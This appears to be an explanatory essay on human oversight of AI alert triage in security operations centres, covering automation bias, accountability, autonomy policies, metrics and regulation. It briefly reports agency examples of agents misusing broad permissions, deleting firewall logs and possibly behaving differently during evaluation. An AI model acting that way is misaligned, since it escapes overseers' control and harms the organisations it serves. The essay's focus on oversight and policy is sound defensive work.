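A SOC with well-trained analysts can still lose human review without anyone deciding to give it up. A SOC manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed predicted how this could happen. People begin to trust AI because it works in their daily lives, then use it at work, where it also does well, until "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" Nothing goes wrong, so they skip it again, and the AI makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

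This prediction is plausible because attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, an analyst who skips 1,000 reviews has about a 90% chance of letting no attacks through, even if the AI misses every attack. If one does get through, the analyst may not hear about it for weeks. Analysts therefore learn from experience that skipping reviews is safe, whether or not it is.

ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work, suggests that they are still reviewing its output. 63% said they had spent more time reviewing AI output over the past year, and 65% said they had spent more time deciding when to trust it. But the amount of output has probably grown too, so each piece may get less attention. ISC2, which certifies security staff, also has an interest in showing that their judgement matters.

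When analysts skip reviews, the AI gains authority even though the written procedure stays the same. A SOC should therefore treat a drop in actual review as a change of policy. If analysts opened the evidence behind 90% of the AI's closures in January and 50% in June, a named manager should either approve the change or reverse it.

### Who answers for an AI error

A security chief in the same interviews asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor. The chief added that customers whose files an attacker has encrypted won't care about the technology and will want someone to be accountable.

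ISC2 asked what happens when an AI recommendation leads to a wrong outcome. NIST's webinar slides, *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), show the answer options in more detail than ISC2's report.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation holds a human decision-maker accountable | 50% |
| It varies with severity or impact | 21% |
| The organisation deals with the issue but holds nobody accountable | 8% |
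| The respondent doesn't know who, if anyone, is accountable | 10% |
| The respondent hasn't experienced this | 11% |

Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, adds the 8% and the 10% and reports that 18% have ambiguous ownership or none. The warning is fair, but some of the 10% may have an owner at their workplace and not know it. The 50% is also less reassuring than it looks, because "a human decision-maker" could mean the analyst who clicked or the executive who bought the tool.

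ISC2 concludes from the last row that 89% of respondents have seen AI recommendations lead to wrong outcomes. The question doesn't quite support that conclusion, since someone could answer from knowledge of company policy without having seen such an outcome.

### What the responsible person needs

In the same survey, 24% of respondents said their organisations often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how it was produced. Another 40% said this happened sometimes. Holding those people responsible for the result is unfair and useless as a safeguard, because they can't prevent a mistake if they have no way to check the AI's verdict.

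An analyst who is held responsible for closing an alert needs the authority to refuse to close it. They should be able to escalate the alert or leave it open without first asking a manager whose targets would suffer. They shouldn't have to prove the AI wrong, since missing evidence is enough reason not to close an alert. If they reasonably override the AI and the alert turns out to be a false alarm, that shouldn't count against them, or they will soon stop overriding it.

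The time allowed for review matters just as much. A manager who gives an analyst two hours to approve 880 verdicts has in effect decided that most of them will go unchecked, but the approvals carry the analyst's name and don't show that the manager made that decision.

The analyst also needs access to the evidence. In the earlier example of the 40-gigabyte transfer, only the backup system's log could show whether the transfer was a backup. An analyst without a login for that system can't responsibly close the alert, however much time they have.

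A fair rule is that responsibility falls on whoever controlled the thing that failed:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The analyst had authority, time and evidence but approved without looking | The analyst |
| The analyst had eight seconds for each verdict | The manager who set the workload |
| The AI lacked a log that this type of alert needs | Whoever approved the AI for that type of alert |
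| The AI closed the alert alone, within its permissions | Whoever approved the permission |
| The vendor changed the model without notice | The vendor, if the contract required notice, and otherwise whoever agreed the contract |

A SOC should agree on this before an incident. Afterwards, the easiest person to blame is the one whose name is on the ticket.

### The dispute over autonomy

Supporters of letting AI close alerts on its own argue that an attack is missed just as surely when nobody reads the alert as when AI wrongly closes it. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* makes this case on behalf of Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. It describes teams that start with an AI that only recommends, log every step, and let it act alone on common alerts once it has a good record. One customer reportedly cut its average investigation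 time by 95%. The article gives no figure for missed attacks, so the time saved doesn't show whether the AI closes alerts correctly.

The opposing view is that closing an alert is a judgement that someone must take responsibility for. Rowe's *AI in the SOC* attributes this view to Dan Petrillo of BlueVoyant, a security firm that monitors other companies' networks. Petrillo argues that missed attacks do too much harm for a SOC to give up human oversight. He adds that an automated system can't resolve some failures alone, such as a firewall update that breaks the software reading the firewall's logs. This is a strong point, because an AI can't detect an attack without incoming data. But Petrillo's argument, like Exaforce's, supports the product his company sells.

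People with less commercial interest in automation also disagree about it. Security chiefs told Thurner and colleagues that automation was essential. They buy these tools and have to deal with the alerts themselves, though some also run SOCs as a business. But the ethics paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that deferring to a machine interferes with an operator's duty to exercise judgement in high-stakes decisions. That is a good objection to an analyst approving an AI's verdicts without thinking, but it applies less clearly to a SOC that openly lets an AI close one kind of alert, because a person used judgement in setting that rule.

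Most independent researchers take a view between the two positions. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, mostly in senior management. The experts weighed their trust in the AI against the type of task, its benefits and its risks. They were happy for AI to monitor large amounts of data, but wanted people to bring knowledge of the organisation to the final decision. Tilbury and Flowerday's review *Humans and Automation* (2024) recommends more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, with analysts in charge of ambiguous ones.

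In many SOCs the AI proposes and a person approves, a compromise that analysts may dislike. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured tasks done entirely by people or entirely by machines and had little desire for anything in between. Their preference doesn't show which arrangement catches more attacks, but approving the AI's verdicts all day is dull, and review most easily becomes a formality under this arrangement.

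A rough calculation shows how much the argument about unread alerts justifies. Suppose ten of a SOC's alerts are real attacks, and its analysts investigate 72% of all alerts (the average implied by Prophet Security's 2026 survey) and recognise 80% of the attacks they look at.

- Analysts alone catch 10 × 0.72 × 0.8 = 5.8 attacks.
- An AI that handles every alert alone does better only if its recall is above 58%.
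- If an AI with 58% recall handles only the alerts that nobody reads, it adds 2.8 × 0.58 = 1.6 attacks, for a total of 7.4.

This assumes that attacks are spread evenly across alerts, but analysts probably pick the more suspicious ones first, which would leave fewer attacks for the AI to find. Even so, a mediocre AI is useful on alerts that nobody would otherwise open, so there is a good case for letting it handle those autonomously. The case is weak for alerts that analysts already investigate well, such as those about administrator accounts, because letting the AI take over there requires much stronger evidence.

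In both cases, someone can take responsibility for the judgement. Even if no one can decide on every alert, a person can always choose which types the AI may close and answer for that choice.

### A written policy

Tilbury and Flowerday propose four success factors for automation in a SOC: task-based automation, process-based automation, appraisal of how well the automation performs, and training analysts to use it. They don't report testing the list. *Humans and Automation* also recommends the four factors, but the same two researchers wrote it, so that isn't independent support. The list is a sensible outline for a policy, and SOCs can most easily neglect the appraisal once a tool seems to work.

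The policy should start with what the AI may do alone. Roch and colleagues describe a range of autonomy levels, in which the AI only supports a decision, acts only with approval, acts unless a person vetoes it, or acts entirely by itself. A SOC should choose a level for each action. It should treat an action that a person can only veto as fully autonomous when nobody is watching, as may happen with a five-minute veto window at three in the morning.

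| Action | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| Search logs, look up addresses and draft reports | Act alone |
| Close a backup alert when the job log matches in time, size and destination | Act alone, with some closures sampled for blind review |
| Close an alert after a failed search or with no positive evidence | Nothing; the alert goes to an analyst |
| Lock an ordinary employee's account | Act alone if the account is forwarding email to an unknown address, and call the analyst on duty |
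| Close an alert about payroll or an administrator account | Gather evidence only |
| Disconnect a server that customers depend on | Recommend; a person approves |
| Change its own permissions, the detection rules or the logs | Never |

Two people should approve any extension of these permissions: the head of the SOC, who is responsible for it, and an analyst who handles that type of alert. An AI's permission to close alerts needs the same care as a playbook (a set of response instructions). One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a playbook becomes official only after at least two people approve it.

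They should base their decision on a written record. For one type of alert, the record might include 60 staged attacks and 300 live closures that analysts reviewed blind. If the AI caught every staged attack and none of the closures hid an attack, the 3/n rule would suggest that the AI misses fewer than 5% of attacks like the staged ones and that fewer than 1% of its closures hide an attack. The live closures are needed because staged attacks may be easier to detect than real ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, warns of a further risk, specific to AI, that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

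Each permission should expire after six months, or as soon as the vendor changes the model. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that checks its AI purchasing agent's permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's wide access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

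For this reason, the AI should act under its own account, never an analyst's. For each alert, the log should record the model version, every search and whether it failed, the evidence for the verdict, and the rule that allowed the action. If a person approved the action, the log should also show which evidence they opened. The AI must not be able to edit the log. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates also deletes firewall logs because someone asked it to and its permissions allowed it.

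The policy should also state when the AI loses a permission. Reasonable triggers are a missed attack, a required log source that stops sending data, or more errors in the blind sample than the approvers accepted. Any analyst on duty who suspects a problem should be able to suspend a permission at once, without first having to convince anyone else. Only the two approvers should be able to restore it.

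Suspending the AI works only if people can take over its work. If the AI closes 40 alerts a day and each would take an analyst 45 minutes, taking them all back adds 30 hours of work a day. A SOC that has cut its staff to match the AI's output can't realistically switch the AI off. The policy should therefore suspend the AI for one type of alert at a time and list which alerts people will take back first.

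Written rules don't guarantee compliance. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees forwarded company data to private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT. People are more likely to follow a policy that also gives them an approved tool and enough time.

### How a speed target undermines the policy

Suppose two analysts each spend six hours on alerts that the AI has called benign. One accepts each verdict after two minutes, while the other spends 12 minutes checking the evidence for each alert.

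| | Accepts the verdict | Checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed or escalated | 180 | 30 |
| Average time per alert | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Real attacks among them, if 1 in 100 verdicts is wrong | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Attacks caught, if checking finds 80% | 0 | 0.24 |

If managers track only average time, the analyst who caught nothing looks six times as good. Measuring accuracy too helps little, because an analyst who accepts every verdict is right 99% of the time. Even hard-working analysts may start to do the same once they notice that it earns better reviews.

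The careful analyst leaves 150 alerts untouched, which is a real problem, but the fast analyst adds no protection by approving them.

Sivesind advises security leaders to stop judging a SOC purely by how fast it resolves cases and to reward thorough checking. Management could also track four measures: the share of seeded errors that analysts catch, the missed attacks found in blind samples, the share of approvals where the analyst opened the evidence, and the share of alerts that the AI closes alone. If average handling time and the catch rate on seeded errors both fall, the SOC is probably getting faster by checking less.

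Speed still matters once someone has confirmed an attack. The Exaforce article recommends measuring how long a team takes to respond to a confirmed threat, including at night and on weekends. This is a better target because analysts can't meet it by closing the alert as benign.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European practitioners disagree about the law. In Thurner and colleagues' interviews, one analyst was sure there were no regulations, while a security engineer thought regulations were "showstoppers".

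Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the rule closest to this subject, and it mentions automation bias by name. As adopted in 2024, it requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to what an analyst needs to take responsibility for a closure, but awareness of over-reliance is a weak safeguard on its own, as the Berlin experiments with warnings showed.

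Like the other main high-risk duties, these don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and employment. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Most SOC tools probably won't fall under them even then. For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers AI used as a safety component, for example in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The European Commission's draft guidelines distinguish such components from those used for cybersecurity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, says the draft excludes systems intended exclusively for cybersecurity. Recital 55, which explains the Act's purpose, makes the same distinction.

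The word "exclusively" could matter to some SOCs. An AI that detects intruders in a power company's network is probably outside the category, but one that also shuts down equipment to prevent physical damage might be inside it. A tool that rates employees' behaviour for their employer could raise a separate question under the employment category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively.

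The Act currently requires an ordinary SOC to train its staff in AI, but doesn't require a person to review each closure. Contracts and other laws may still require that review.

### What official guidance recommends

The US standards agency NIST is writing advice that applies more directly to SOCs. Its *Cyber AI Profile* covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and still listed the profile as a draft in August, when it published a workshop summary by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026). According to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*, the draft emphasises clear accountability among leaders and human oversight of actions that involve AI. The profile is voluntary, and a SOC that uses the draft now should expect the details to change.

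The six national agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, are much stricter about AI agents. In guidance published on 1 May 2026, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

Taken literally, this would rule out much of what vendors sell to SOCs. An agent that investigates alerts has to read login records, emails and the logs of critical servers, and wrongly closing an alert can do great harm. The agencies wrote for every kind of organisation and agent, so they may not have had alert triage in mind. One of them, the UK's NCSC, also supports automating defensive actions, starting with the least risky.

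A SOC can follow much of the advice by giving its agent read-only access to the logs needed for each type of alert and letting only people close serious alerts. If it lets the agent do more, it should give the reason in its policy.

The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary. If one badly written detection rule produces 300 harmless alerts a week, correcting the rule may be safer than authorising an AI to close them.
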